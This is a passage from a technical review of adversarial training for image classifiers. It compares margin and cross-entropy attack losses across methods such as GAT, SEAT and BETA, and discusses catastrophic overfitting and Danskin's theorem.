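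Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed such a collapse by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a ten-step attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout, and measured training loss and robustness along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level while robustness fell by 69–77%, so once the weights start to drift, minimising the training loss does almost nothing to bring them back.

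The collapse can look like progress if the test uses too few attack steps. After the collapse, 86% of images were still correctly classified under three PGD steps of size 2, although ten steps broke the network.

A margin attack may not prevent this. Pan suggests that growing logit margins could flatten the cross-entropy surface until short attacks stall, and the margin loss's gradient doesn't shrink in that way. But a sign step doesn't depend on the gradient's size unless the gradient rounds to zero, and the fall in cosine similarity shows that the gradient's direction had changed. If the logits themselves curve sharply within the allowed set, the margin gradient will be misleading too.

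### Smoothing the surface without a margin loss

Qin and colleagues attacked the curvature directly. Their update loss is

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\, \gamma(\varepsilon, x) + \mu\, \big|\delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x)\big|$$

Here δ is the perturbation at which the linear prediction is most wrong, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. The short attack searches for this δ instead of the perturbation with the highest loss. In the experiment with one and two attack steps, μ was zero, which left only the clean cross-entropy and the linearity penalty.

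| Attack steps in training | Plain adversarial training | Linearity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00% | 1.60% |
| 2 | 0.00% | 44.50% |

With two attack steps, smoothing the loss surface raised accuracy under MultiTargeted from zero to nearly the level that plain adversarial training reached with four on a slightly wider network, even though the attack used in training was not designed to cause errors. Smoothing was still not enough with only one step.

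The linearity penalty also made accuracy depend less on the choice of test attack. Qin and colleagues trained a 40-layer network using plain adversarial training with 15 attack steps, and it scored 55.26% under an untargeted margin attack and 49.79% under MultiTargeted, a stronger attack. With the penalty, the same architecture scored slightly lower under the margin attack, at 54.95%, but three points higher under MultiTargeted, at 52.81%.

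The plain network's fall of 5.47 points is as large as the gap on Uesato and colleagues' 106-layer network, although Qin and colleagues define plain training with cross-entropy in both places. A large gap under MultiTargeted can therefore occur without a margin attack in training. Both teams used Adam in the training attack, which could be part of the reason. The masking that Gowal and colleagues found in ten-step margin training is better evidence of the margin loss's effect, because they changed the loss and kept sign steps.

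A new one-step method can score higher because its attack finds harder examples, because its update smooths the loss surface, or because the test misses more of its errors. Most methods change the attack and the update together, so their headline results can't show how much each effect contributed.

### Guided Adversarial Training

Sriramanan and colleagues proposed both an attack for testing networks and a method for training them. The attack, the Guided Adversarial Margin Attack or GAMA, climbs

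$$\max_{i \ne y} p_i(x+\delta) - p_y(x+\delta) + \lambda\, \big\| p(x+\delta) - p(x) \big\|_2^2$$

The first two terms are a margin between probabilities instead of logits. The last term rewards any change in the predicted probabilities, and its gradient is

$$2\lambda \sum_i \big(p_i(x+\delta) - p_i(x)\big)\, \nabla_x p_i(x+\delta)$$

The classes whose probabilities have already changed most get the most weight, so the term tends to keep the attack moving in the direction it started. Sriramanan and colleagues compare this to momentum. The term's gradient is zero at the clean image, so it can only help once something else has moved the image. The random noise added at the start of the attack does this.

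Another aim was to make the function smoother for the early steps. In the 100-step attack, λ starts at 50 and falls linearly to zero over the first 25 steps, so the remaining 75 steps maximise the margin alone. Without this decay, the attack would keep rewarding changes in probability that don't help cause an error.

The training method, Guided Adversarial Training or GAT, does not use the margin. Sriramanan and colleagues replaced it with cross-entropy because they consider cross-entropy a better training objective and wanted attack and update to share a loss. The supplement to their paper gives the one-step attack as

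$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\Big( \delta_0 + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_{\delta_0} \big[ \mathrm{CE}(x+\delta_0, y) + \lambda \| p(x+\delta_0) - p(x) \|_2^2 \big],\; -\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon \Big)$$

On CIFAR-10, the starting noise $\delta_0$ moves each intensity up or down by 4. If the gradient points the same way as the noise, the step of 8 leaves the intensity 12 from its original value, and clipping reduces this distance to 8. If the gradient points the other way, the intensity ends 4 from its original value.

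The update loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, y) + \lambda \big\| p(x+\delta) - p(x) \big\|_2^2$$

As in TRADES, the perturbed image enters the training loss only through the penalty. With a single step, λ does not decay within the attack. For the smaller network, λ starts at 10 and increases fourfold late in training. The attack sets λ to zero in alternate iterations, which adds variety to the training examples, but the weight update keeps the penalty.

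The results for ResNet-18, a small standard network, were:

| Training method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step FGSM with a random start | 82.83% | 46.41% | 43.12% |
| GAT, one step | 80.49% | 53.13% | 47.30% |
| PGD adversarial training | 82.67% | 47.35% | 44.57% |
| TRADES, ten steps | 81.73% | 52.39% | 48.75% |

GAT improves on the older one-step method in both tests. It beats TRADES by 0.74 points under PGD but trails it by 1.45 under AutoAttack, so the claim that it matches ten-step training depends on PGD, the weaker test.

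### Which part of GAT helps

An experiment in the supplement changes the attack and the update separately. The standard update is cross-entropy on clean and perturbed images.

| Attack | Update | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 34.23% | 33.16% |
| Guided | Standard | 33.57% | 32.29% |
| Standard | GAT | 51.80% | 44.21% |
| Guided | GAT | 53.08% | 47.30% |

Changing the update raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 11 points with the standard attack and by 15 with the guided one. Changing the attack raises it by 3.09 points with the GAT update but lowers it by 0.87 with the standard update. The smoothing penalty therefore accounts for most of the gain, and the guided attack helps only when the penalty is used. This makes sense if a one-step attack needs a fairly linear loss surface for its direction to be useful.

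The gain of 3.09 points may also be an overestimate. Sriramanan and colleagues describe the standard one-step attack as taking a step of ε minus the noise, or 4 instead of 8, so their comparison may include the effect of a larger step. They also retrained GAT six times and got accuracies between 51.70% and 52.35% under 100-step PGD. The network in the table scored 53.08%, above all six, while the network trained with the standard attack scored 51.80%, within that range.

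AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 7.59 points after training with the standard attack and GAT update, but by 5.78 points after training with the guided attack. If this difference holds across runs, the guided attack removes some weaknesses that PGD doesn't expose.

Another run used the full margin objective for both the attack and the update, and reached 23.22% clean accuracy and 10.98% AutoAttack accuracy. The margin clearly failed as an update loss here, but no one-step training run in the supplement combines a margin attack with a cross-entropy update.

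Their ten-step variant, TR-GAT, does use a margin in its training attack, which alternates between the usual TRADES attack and a version of GAMA. On ResNet-18, it reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.75% for TRADES. On a larger Wide ResNet, it beat TRADES by 1.28 points under 20-step PGD but by only 0.14 under AutoAttack. Sriramanan and colleagues argue that guided attacks matter less here because multi-step training is limited by the amount of data rather than the strength of the attack.

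TR-GAT also changes how the attack moves. Its version of GAMA uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which replaces the step and clipping with

$$\delta \leftarrow (1-a)\,\delta + a\,\varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_\delta L$$

Each update moves the perturbation a fraction $a$ of the way towards a corner of the allowed set, so the perturbation never leaves the set. Against a TRADES network, ten steps of this attack with $a$ starting at 0.5 left 54.27% accuracy, compared with 54.95% for ten PGD steps on the same loss. The update rule helped the short attack more than the probability term did, since adding that term to a ten-step margin attack only changed accuracy from 54.87% to 54.96%.

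### A one-step margin attack

In *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, Zhuorong Li and Dawei Yu do put the margin loss into a one-step training attack. Their method, SEAT, starts from uniform noise and takes one sign step of size 1.25ε on

$$\max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y + \lambda\, \big| \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x) \big|$$

The last term is the linearity error of Qin and colleagues, measured at the current perturbation instead of the worst one. The attack increases it and the update reduces it, with λ = 0.5 in both. The update loss is

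$$\big| \mathrm{CE}(x+\delta, y) - b \big| + b + \lambda\, \big| \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x) \big|$$

The constant $b$ sets a floor for cross-entropy, and using such a floor is called flooding. The first part is ordinary cross-entropy as long as its value is above $b$. If the value falls below $b$, the gradient changes sign and pushes cross-entropy back up, which discourages overfitting to the one-step examples.

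With flooding, SEAT reached 50.9% robust accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, compared with 49.0% for ten-step TRADES. Under AutoAttack, TRADES did better, with 46.4% to SEAT's 45.8%. Li and Yu say that SEAT matches ten-step training in 3% of the training time. Some of that reduction comes from training for 30 epochs instead of 100. Each SEAT epoch took 1.5 minutes, about 11% of the 13.2 minutes for TRADES.

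Their ablation removes one component at a time:

| Version | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 54.08% | 45.8% |
| Without the proposed attack | 50.20% | 44.3% |
| Without the linearity term | 46.06% | 42.2% |
| Without flooding | 50.66% | 44.3% |

Under AutoAttack, the attack contributes 1.5 points and the linearity term 3.6. Both figures more than double under PGD, which is a weaker test and so exaggerates the benefit of every component. The smoothing term again matters more than the attack. Since the proposed attack contains both the margin and the linearity term, its 1.5 points don't measure the margin alone.

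Two of the paper's tables allow a closer comparison. If the version without the linearity term drops it from both the attack and the update, it uses a random start, a step of 1.25ε on the margin loss, and flooded cross-entropy for the update. FGSM with a random start uses the same step size but attacks cross-entropy and trains without flooding. Their AutoAttack accuracies are 42.2% and 41.5%, respectively. On this reading, the margin attack and flooding together gain 0.7 points, little more than the sampling error of either figure.

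The tables are also inconsistent. PGD adversarial training scores 43.4% under AutoAttack but 37.9% under Square, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack. On the same network and images, accuracy under an ensemble can't be higher than under one of its own attacks, so the figures must come from different networks or settings, or contain an error. This makes a difference of a point or two between versions weak evidence.

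Li and Yu report that the margin attack helps more in single-step than in multi-step training. They support this with the slightly flatter loss surfaces mentioned earlier, but give no accuracies. The linearity term is also meant to flatten the loss surface. GAT gains more in one-step than in ten-step training, but its one-step attack maximises cross-entropy, so this result can't confirm the claim about the margin.

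### Cross-entropy against the number of steps

A simple experiment would settle much of this. It would run both attacks on one network from the same perturbed images and record the mean cross-entropy each reaches after one, two, five and ten steps. Neither the GAT paper nor the SEAT paper includes this comparison, and neither does any later work found for this report.

The GAT supplement plots cross-entropy at each step, but both attacks plotted use the margin loss. On a TRADES network, GAMA reached higher cross-entropy than the plain margin attack, and cross-entropy could rise fully only after GAMA's extra probability term had faded. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares the cross-entropy and margin losses on the same networks, but uses robust accuracy as the measure.

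The nearest numbers are also accuracies. Sriramanan and colleagues attacked a Wide ResNet trained with TRADES, once with ten steps and once with 100:

| Attack loss | Accuracy after 10 steps | Accuracy after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 56.70% | 55.61% |
| Margin of logits | 55.04% | 54.19% |
| Margin of probabilities | 54.87% | 53.94% |

Ten steps on the logit margin caused more errors than 100 steps on cross-entropy. This is good evidence that short attacks on a fixed, already robust network cause more errors with the margin loss than with cross-entropy.

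These figures are weaker evidence that the margin mainly saves time. In the two-input example, cross-entropy caught up with the margin attack by its eighth step. Here the logit margin's lead shrinks only from 1.66 points at 10 steps to 1.42 at 100. Most of the lead at 10 steps must have some other cause, such as images on which the cross-entropy attack settles at a point that the network still classifies correctly. Speed may matter more in the first few steps, which these figures don't cover.

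We also can't tell from the accuracies which attack reached higher cross-entropy, since an attack can cause more errors with a lower cross-entropy. The linearity bound gives only a rough limit on the difference. On an image with γ near 0.1, the margin attack can raise cross-entropy by at most about 0.2 more than one full cross-entropy step does, but γ may be much larger for some images in a robust network.

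The missing experiment would be more useful if run on two networks, one from before catastrophic overfitting and one from after. Before the collapse, attacks using the two losses may reach nearly the same cross-entropy. After it, a difference between them could show whether the margin gradient still gives a useful attack direction or has failed along with the cross-entropy gradient.

### One-step training since 2024

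Recent work has mostly focused on keeping the network smooth. *SORA* (2026) groups remedies for catastrophic overfitting into strategies that include random noise, regularisation and adaptive step sizes. One of the simplest remedies, N-FGSM, draws its starting noise from a range twice as wide as the allowed set and doesn't clip the result. De Palma, Durand and colleagues note in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) that N-FGSM works at larger ε than the ordinary random start without extra computation, but that stronger attacks still require explicit regularisation.

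De Palma and colleagues used a different kind of regularisation, based on interval bounds. These bounds track the lowest and highest value that each unit of the network could take over the whole allowed set, so they don't depend on the attack finding the right perturbation. Combining them with a one-step attack prevented catastrophic overfitting in common training setups, and in some of them matched or beat five-step PGD training. However, the bounds are loose and can reduce clean accuracy.

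Smoothing the loss also helps when the attack may change only a few pixels. In that setting, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) finds that softer labels and a TRADES-style update greatly narrow the gap between one-step and multi-step training, and also improve multi-step training itself.

Comparisons between one-step methods used to mix the method with the network and training schedule. GAT scored 39.0% under AutoAttack in the SEAT paper, after 60 epochs, and 47.30% in its own, after 100. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) addresses this by training more than twenty fast methods with the same networks, schedules and data. Pan uses its results as baselines, and the AutoAttack accuracies include:

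| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| The same, with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| GAT | 49.15% | 22.06% | 11.33% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

GAT is still within about a point of the best fast methods on CIFAR-10, but falls well behind on datasets with more classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it trails N-FGSM by more than seven points. Pan found a similar drop in a related method, NuAT, and traced it to a smoothing penalty that was too strong for the harder datasets. GAT may have the same problem, in which case tuning would close some of the gap. Pan's comparison does not include SEAT.

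Pan's own method uses a one-step attack to increase cross-entropy, adding a smoothing term in alternate training steps. The weight update penalises differences between the clean and perturbed logits, both for each image and across the batch. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without further protection. Pan therefore resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. None of the four protected runs collapsed, though four runs are too few to rule out a fairly high failure rate.

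Such random collapses make single-run ablations hard to trust. In the benchmark, FGSM with a random start averaged 43.09% on CIFAR-10. Its standard deviation was 5.33 points, several times the 1.5 points that SEAT's attack appeared to contribute. Averaging the weights added over six points to multi-step PGD training without changing the attack loss.

Weak tests also still affect how methods rank. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a one-step method with 56.12% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, higher than any method in the benchmark. Under AutoAttack it scored 49.62%, below both NuAT and LIET. Pan found a collapsed network that kept a high validation score under ten-step PGD, a test that detects most collapses.

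## Attack and update as a game with two different objectives

In the experiments so far, the choice of attack loss was a practical one. Robey and colleagues argue that the attack and the update should use different losses on principle, because a loss that is safe to minimise may be a poor one to maximise. Ordinary adversarial training is a zero-sum game in which the attacker maximises the same cross-entropy that the defender minimises. In their version, the attacker maximises a margin while the defender still minimises cross-entropy, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

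### Two one-line proofs

Count the error on an input as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is an upper bound on it:

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{wrong}] \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{CE}}{\log 2}$$

If the model misclassifies the example, some other class is at least as probable as the true class, so $p_y \le 1/2$ and cross-entropy is at least log 2. If the model classifies it correctly, the left side is 0, and the inequality holds because cross-entropy is never negative.

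Averaged over many inputs, the inequality caps the error rate, so lowering cross-entropy is a sound objective for the defender. For example, a mean cross-entropy of 0.1 means that at most 0.1/0.693, or 14.4%, of the answers are wrong.

The second proof concerns the margin loss, which is positive exactly when some wrong class has a higher logit than the true class. Ignoring ties, this is the definition of misclassification, so an adversarial example exists within the allowed set exactly when the highest margin loss in that set is positive.

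Cross-entropy has no such equivalence for the attacker, because it is an upper bound on the error, and raising the bound need not raise the error. In the earlier pair of inputs, the correctly classified one had a cross-entropy of 2.21 and the misclassified one 0.71. Robey and colleagues add that the bound can be arbitrarily high while the error is zero.

That last claim requires the number of classes to grow, because with $C$ classes the cross-entropy of a correct answer is at most $\log C$. The defender's guarantee on a single input also holds only when cross-entropy is below $\log 2$. A weight update that made the model treat the first of the two inputs as it treats the second would lower cross-entropy by 1.5 and create an error.

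### The two-level problem

Putting each player's loss in its place gives

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\; \mathrm{CE}(x+\delta^*, y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \max_{j \ne y} \big( z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta) \big)$$

The inner problem is now exactly equivalent to searching for an error. Only the outer problem uses a surrogate, which is an upper bound on the quantity to be minimised.

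Robey and colleagues say that the usual formulation "voids all guarantees" on robustness. This is too strong if the attacker solves its problem exactly. Let $\delta_M$ be an exact maximiser of the margin loss. Then

$$\max_\delta \mathbf{1}[\text{wrong}] \;=\; \mathbf{1}[\text{wrong at } \delta_M] \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{CE}(x+\delta_M)}{\log 2} \;\le\; \max_\delta \frac{\mathrm{CE}(x+\delta)}{\log 2}$$

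The last term is the ordinary min-max objective divided by log 2. It is an upper bound on the worst-case error, so if a network's exact worst-case cross-entropy on an image is below log 2 (about 0.693), that image has no adversarial example. The new objective is a tighter bound on this error. Neither bound is guaranteed to hold when PGD replaces the exact maximum, because PGD may find a perturbation with a small loss while another allowed perturbation causes an error.

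### BETA

The inner problem contains a maximum over classes, which makes it non-smooth. Robey and colleagues split it into one smooth problem per wrong class and call the resulting attack BETA, for "best targeted attack". It is the MultiTargeted idea moved into training:

```
for each batch of images x with true classes y:
    for each wrong class j:
        δ_j ← random perturbation in the allowed set
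        repeat K times:
            g ← gradient of z_j(x + δ_j) − z_y(x + δ_j) with respect to δ_j
            δ_j ← project(δ_j after an optimiser step uphill along g)
    j* ← for each image, the class with the highest final z_j(x + δ_j) − z_y(x + δ_j)
    h ← gradient of CE(network(x + δ_j*), y) with respect to θ
    θ ← θ − learning rate · h
```

The attack optimises a separate perturbation for each wrong class, so a misleading class can't divert the search from the others. It can use a standard optimiser such as Adam or RMSprop, which rescales each entry of the gradient using a running average of that entry's square.

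With $K$ attack steps and $C$ classes, ordinary PGD training needs $K+1$ forward-backward passes per batch, and BETA needs $(C-1)K+1$. For ten steps and ten classes, PGD needs 11 passes and BETA needs 91, about eight times as many. For ten steps and a hundred classes, BETA needs 991, about 90 times as many as PGD. The attacks on different classes can run in parallel, which saves time but not computation.

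The equivalence proof doesn't require a separate attack for each target. The order of the two maximisations makes no difference, so an exact untargeted margin attack would solve the same problem. Separate targets can help only because PGD is inexact. Gowal and colleagues found masking after untargeted margin training, which is a reason to expect that separate targets might help.

### The smoothed variant

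BETA discards eight of its nine perturbations. A smoothed version trains on all of them, weighting the cross-entropy at each by

$$\lambda_j = \frac{e^{\mu M_j}}{\sum_{i \ne y} e^{\mu M_i}}$$

where $M_j$ is the margin that the attack on class $j$ reached. A large μ puts nearly all the weight on the best perturbation, and a small μ spreads it evenly.

Robey and colleagues justify the weights by adding an entropy term to the attacker's problem. This gives an upper bound on the original objective, not a lower bound as they say. Entropy is never negative, so adding it can only raise the value, and the result exceeds the highest margin by at most $\log(C-1)/\mu$.

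Averaging does not affect the targeted attacks, since each still maximises its own margin, but it can remove the defender's guarantee. Suppose one attack succeeds with a margin of 0.1, the other eight stop at −1, and at each perturbation every class except the true one and the target has negligible probability. With μ = 1, the successful attack gets 27% of the weight. The averaged cross-entropy is then 0.43, well under log 2, even though the network has an adversarial example. The paper's accuracy results are for the unsmoothed version.

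### An exact maximum that is not an error

An appendix to the paper shows that cross-entropy can fail even when the attacker solves its problem perfectly. A linear classifier has two inputs and three classes, with logits

$$z_1 = -x_2, \qquad z_2 = -x_1, \qquad z_3 = x_1$$

The input is (0, −1) and class 1 is correct, so the logits start at (1, 0, 0). The perturbation (η₁, η₂) may have a Euclidean length of at most 0.8. Cross-entropy is then

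$$\log\big(1 + e^{\eta_2 - 1}(e^{\eta_1} + e^{-\eta_1})\big)$$

Raising η₂ lowers the true class's logit. Moving η₁ in either direction raises one rival class's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount. The attacker has to divide a fixed length between η₁ and η₂.

The maximum lies on the circle, where $\eta_2 = \sqrt{0.64 - \eta_1^2}$. Robey and colleagues read its position off a plot, but the slope confirms it. For positive η₁, the logarithm of the expression that multiplies out inside the cross-entropy has slope

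$$\tanh \eta_1 - \frac{\eta_1}{\sqrt{0.64-\eta_1^2}}$$

The first term is less than η₁ and the second is at least η₁/0.8, so the slope is negative. By symmetry, cross-entropy is highest at η₁ = 0.

| Perturbation | Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0) | 0.551 | −1 | right |
| (0, 0.8), highest cross-entropy | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.970 | −0.2 | right |
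| (0.566, 0.566), highest margin | (0.434, −0.566, 0.566) | 0.920 | 0.131 | wrong |

The cross-entropy attack uses its whole perturbation to lower the true class's score, but both rivals still score slightly below it. The margin attack raises one rival above the true class and causes a misclassification. More steps or restarts would not help the cross-entropy attack, because its only local maximum is (0, 0.8), where it fails. Dividing the loss by log 2 gives a concrete case of the chain of bounds, in which the worst-case error is 1, the bound from the margin perturbation is 1.33 and the bound from the cross-entropy maximum is 1.40.

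This example depends on the round constraint. If each input could change independently by up to 0.8, the attacker would not have to choose between them. Cross-entropy would be highest at (0.8, 0.8) or (−0.8, 0.8), and the model misclassifies both points. But the failure can still occur under an ℓ∞ bound, as it did in the earlier example with two inputs and two rivals.

### What BETA training achieved

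Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested each with five attacks, including 40-step PGD, ten-step BETA and Auto-PGD. They tested both the weights that did best on held-out images and the final weights from each run. Since every attack gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, the table lists the lowest of the five results.

| Training method | Attack gradients per image | Clean, best weights | Robust, best weights | Robust, last weights |
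|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 10 | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 10 | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 45 | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 90 | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 180 | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With the best weights, ten-step BETA is 0.68 points more robust than ten-step PGD and 1.66 points more accurate on clean images, but its attack takes nine times as much computation. BETA fails as a way to reduce the computation of a short attack schedule, since five-step BETA takes 4.5 times as much attack computation as ten-step PGD and is 2.20 points less robust.

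The larger difference is in the last column. PGD training lost 4.19 points to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines. Ten-step BETA lost 0.20 points.

How much the baseline overfitted is uncertain, because the two attacks give different estimates. Between the best and last weights, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell by 6.46 points under 40-step PGD but by only 1.74 under Auto-PGD, which is normally at least as strong. Accuracy fell less with BETA under both attacks, so the evidence that BETA reduces overfitting is stronger than the evidence for how much it does so. The table has one result per setting and no measure of the variation between runs.

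Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong surrogate loss in the attack. The upper-bound argument doesn't imply this, because robust overfitting is a gap between training and test images and the argument applies equally to both. BETA also changes several things together, since it uses separate targets, nine times as many gradients and a choice among nine finished perturbations. The paper lacks comparisons with untargeted margin training and with training on the highest-loss result of nine cross-entropy attacks, which would show whether the mismatch of losses matters. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), Robey's thesis, repeats the argument and the method in a chapter.

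The evidence for using BETA to test robustness is better. On nine networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, BETA with 30 steps and one start per class gave accuracies that differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 to 0.17 points, and it ran 5.11 times faster on average. But the targeted version of Auto-PGD, also with 30 steps and one start, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine, so the result supports targeted margins in general. Robey and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results for the networks they trained with BETA, where hidden weaknesses would matter most.

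### Reflecting cross-entropy

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) makes a similar proposal and gives more direct evidence about training. Mianjy and Arora also object to maximising an upper bound on the error. For two classes, let $m$ be the true class's logit minus the other's. The usual loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Their attack instead maximises its reflection, $-\log(1+e^{m})$, which is a lower bound on the error.

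The reflected loss is useful to an attacker because it rises whenever $m$ falls. Being a lower bound is not enough, since a constant of −5 would be one too. The loss is also always negative, so its value can never be used to prove an error. With two classes, ordinary cross-entropy also rises whenever $m$ falls, so the two losses have the same maximisers.

The reflection changes the size of the gradient from a multiple of $1-p_y$ to a multiple of $p_y$. Apart from a constant and a sign, the reflected loss is the objective $f_5$ from Carlini and Wagner's comparison. It is also concave in $m$, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a poor local maximum when the model is linear. Mianjy and Arora use the concavity to prove that PGD finds a good attack on a two-layer network whenever a sufficiently strong one exists, and that adversarial training then succeeds on linearly separable data.

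Their two-class experiment, on handwritten zeros and ones, matches the algebra. The losses gave the same error rates, to three decimal places, with both attacks that take the sign of the gradient. With a Euclidean version of PGD, an ordinary network's error rate was 0.3% under cross-entropy and 25.6% under the reflected loss. This resembles the case of the detector whose PGD code lacked the sign step.

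For more than two classes, Mianjy and Arora maximise the log-probability of the top rival. At logits of (2, 1, 0), this weights the three logit gradients by −0.665, 0.755 and −0.090, which is close to the margin's −1, 1 and 0. They trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs with each attack, and tested it with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts. With ε = 8/255 in training, robust accuracy was:

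| Attack steps in training | Cross-entropy attack | Reflected attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.06% | 20.10% |
| 4 | 34.21% | 34.19% |
| 16 | 48.92% | 48.79% |
| 32 | 48.94% | 48.83% |

Across all 16 combinations of step count and training ε, the results for the two losses never differed by more than 0.61 points. This counts against the idea that focusing on the top rival class makes a short attack much better for training. The evidence isn't decisive, because the reflected loss only approximates the margin and PGD might miss weaknesses that a targeted test would find. The two-step networks also kept 90% clean accuracy, which suggests their training attacks were weak whichever loss they maximised.

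Mianjy and Arora point out the decoy problem themselves. In their example, the logits start at (2, 1, 0) and the input may move by 0.3. The second logit can never reach the first, but the third can rise to 3. An attack that always targets the highest-scoring wrong class misses the third class, but BETA would find it.

### Danskin's theorem

The main case for using equal losses comes from calculus. Write $g(\theta, \delta)$ for the cross-entropy on one image and $\phi(\theta) = \max_\delta g(\theta,\delta)$ for its worst case. The best perturbation changes when the weights change, so it isn't obvious that an update can treat it as fixed. By the chain rule,

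$$\frac{d\phi}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial \delta}\,\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}$$

The usual update keeps only the first term. At an interior maximum the second term is zero because the slope in δ is zero. On the boundary, the perturbation can only slide in directions along which the slope is also zero. Danskin's theorem makes this precise, without assuming that the maximiser varies smoothly. If $g$ is smooth in the weights and the maximiser $\delta^*$ is unique, then

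$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

With several maximisers, the theorem gives only the rate of change in a direction $h$:

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta^* \in \arg\max_\delta g(\theta,\delta)} \; h^\top \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) shows that a step against the gradient at a single maximiser does not always lower the worst-case loss, contrary to what Mądry and colleagues inferred. Volkan Cevher, who worked on the 2023 paper, gives a short counterexample in his lecture slides. Let $g = \theta\delta$ with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is $\phi(\theta) = |\theta|$. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, and a step to θ = −0.1 raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.1.

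The original proof shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, then wrongly concludes that it falls in the opposite direction. At a kink, such as the one in $|\theta|$, the loss can rise in both directions. A descent direction has to lower the loss at every maximiser.

Ties may be common in practice, since Cevher's slides show that PGD runs from different starts end at perturbations that are far apart but have similar losses. Latorre and colleagues propose a corrected direction, which raised robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10 and was more stable. Yet ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with standard ReLU activations and batch normalisation, so the theorem is a weak guide to what works. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why PGD did better.

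### Why both attacks break the condition

A perturbation found with a margin loss breaks the condition because it maximises a different function from the cross-entropy used in the update. At the margin maximiser in the ε = 0.8 example, sliding the perturbation along the circle towards (0, 0.8) doesn't change the winning margin to first order, but raises cross-entropy at a rate of 0.17 per radian. If a weight update rotates the best margin perturbation, the rotation changes cross-entropy by an amount that the update's gradient leaves out. That gradient therefore need not be the gradient of the worst-case cross-entropy, or even of the cross-entropy in the two-level problem.

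The term that the usual update ignores is often zero under an ℓ∞ bound. If the logits are nearly linear, the best margin perturbation is usually at a corner of the allowed set, and a small change in the weights doesn't move it. It jumps to another corner only when an entry of the input gradient changes sign or a different class becomes the strongest competitor to the true class. Between jumps, the usual update follows the gradient of the two-level objective.

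A few steps on cross-entropy fail too, because they don't reach the maximum, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor inner solution can give a zero gradient and stop training. A simple example is $g = \theta\delta$ with δ between 0 and 1. At θ = 1, the worst case is δ = 1, where the gradient with respect to θ is 1, but an attack that stays at δ = 0 gives a gradient of 0.

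Mądry and colleagues defend approximate attacks by shrinking the allowed set until the local maximum found by PGD is its global maximum, then applying the theorem to the smaller set. The same reasoning would justify any perturbation, because the set can shrink to that single point. The argument then shows only that a small gradient step on the weights lowers the loss on the perturbed image used for training, which is equally true of an image found by gradient ascent on a margin loss.

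### The higher cross-entropy is the tighter bound

Since neither short attack meets the condition exactly, a more useful comparison is how far each falls short. Any allowed perturbation gives a lower bound on the inner maximum:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x+\delta) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta'\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{CE}(x+\delta')$$

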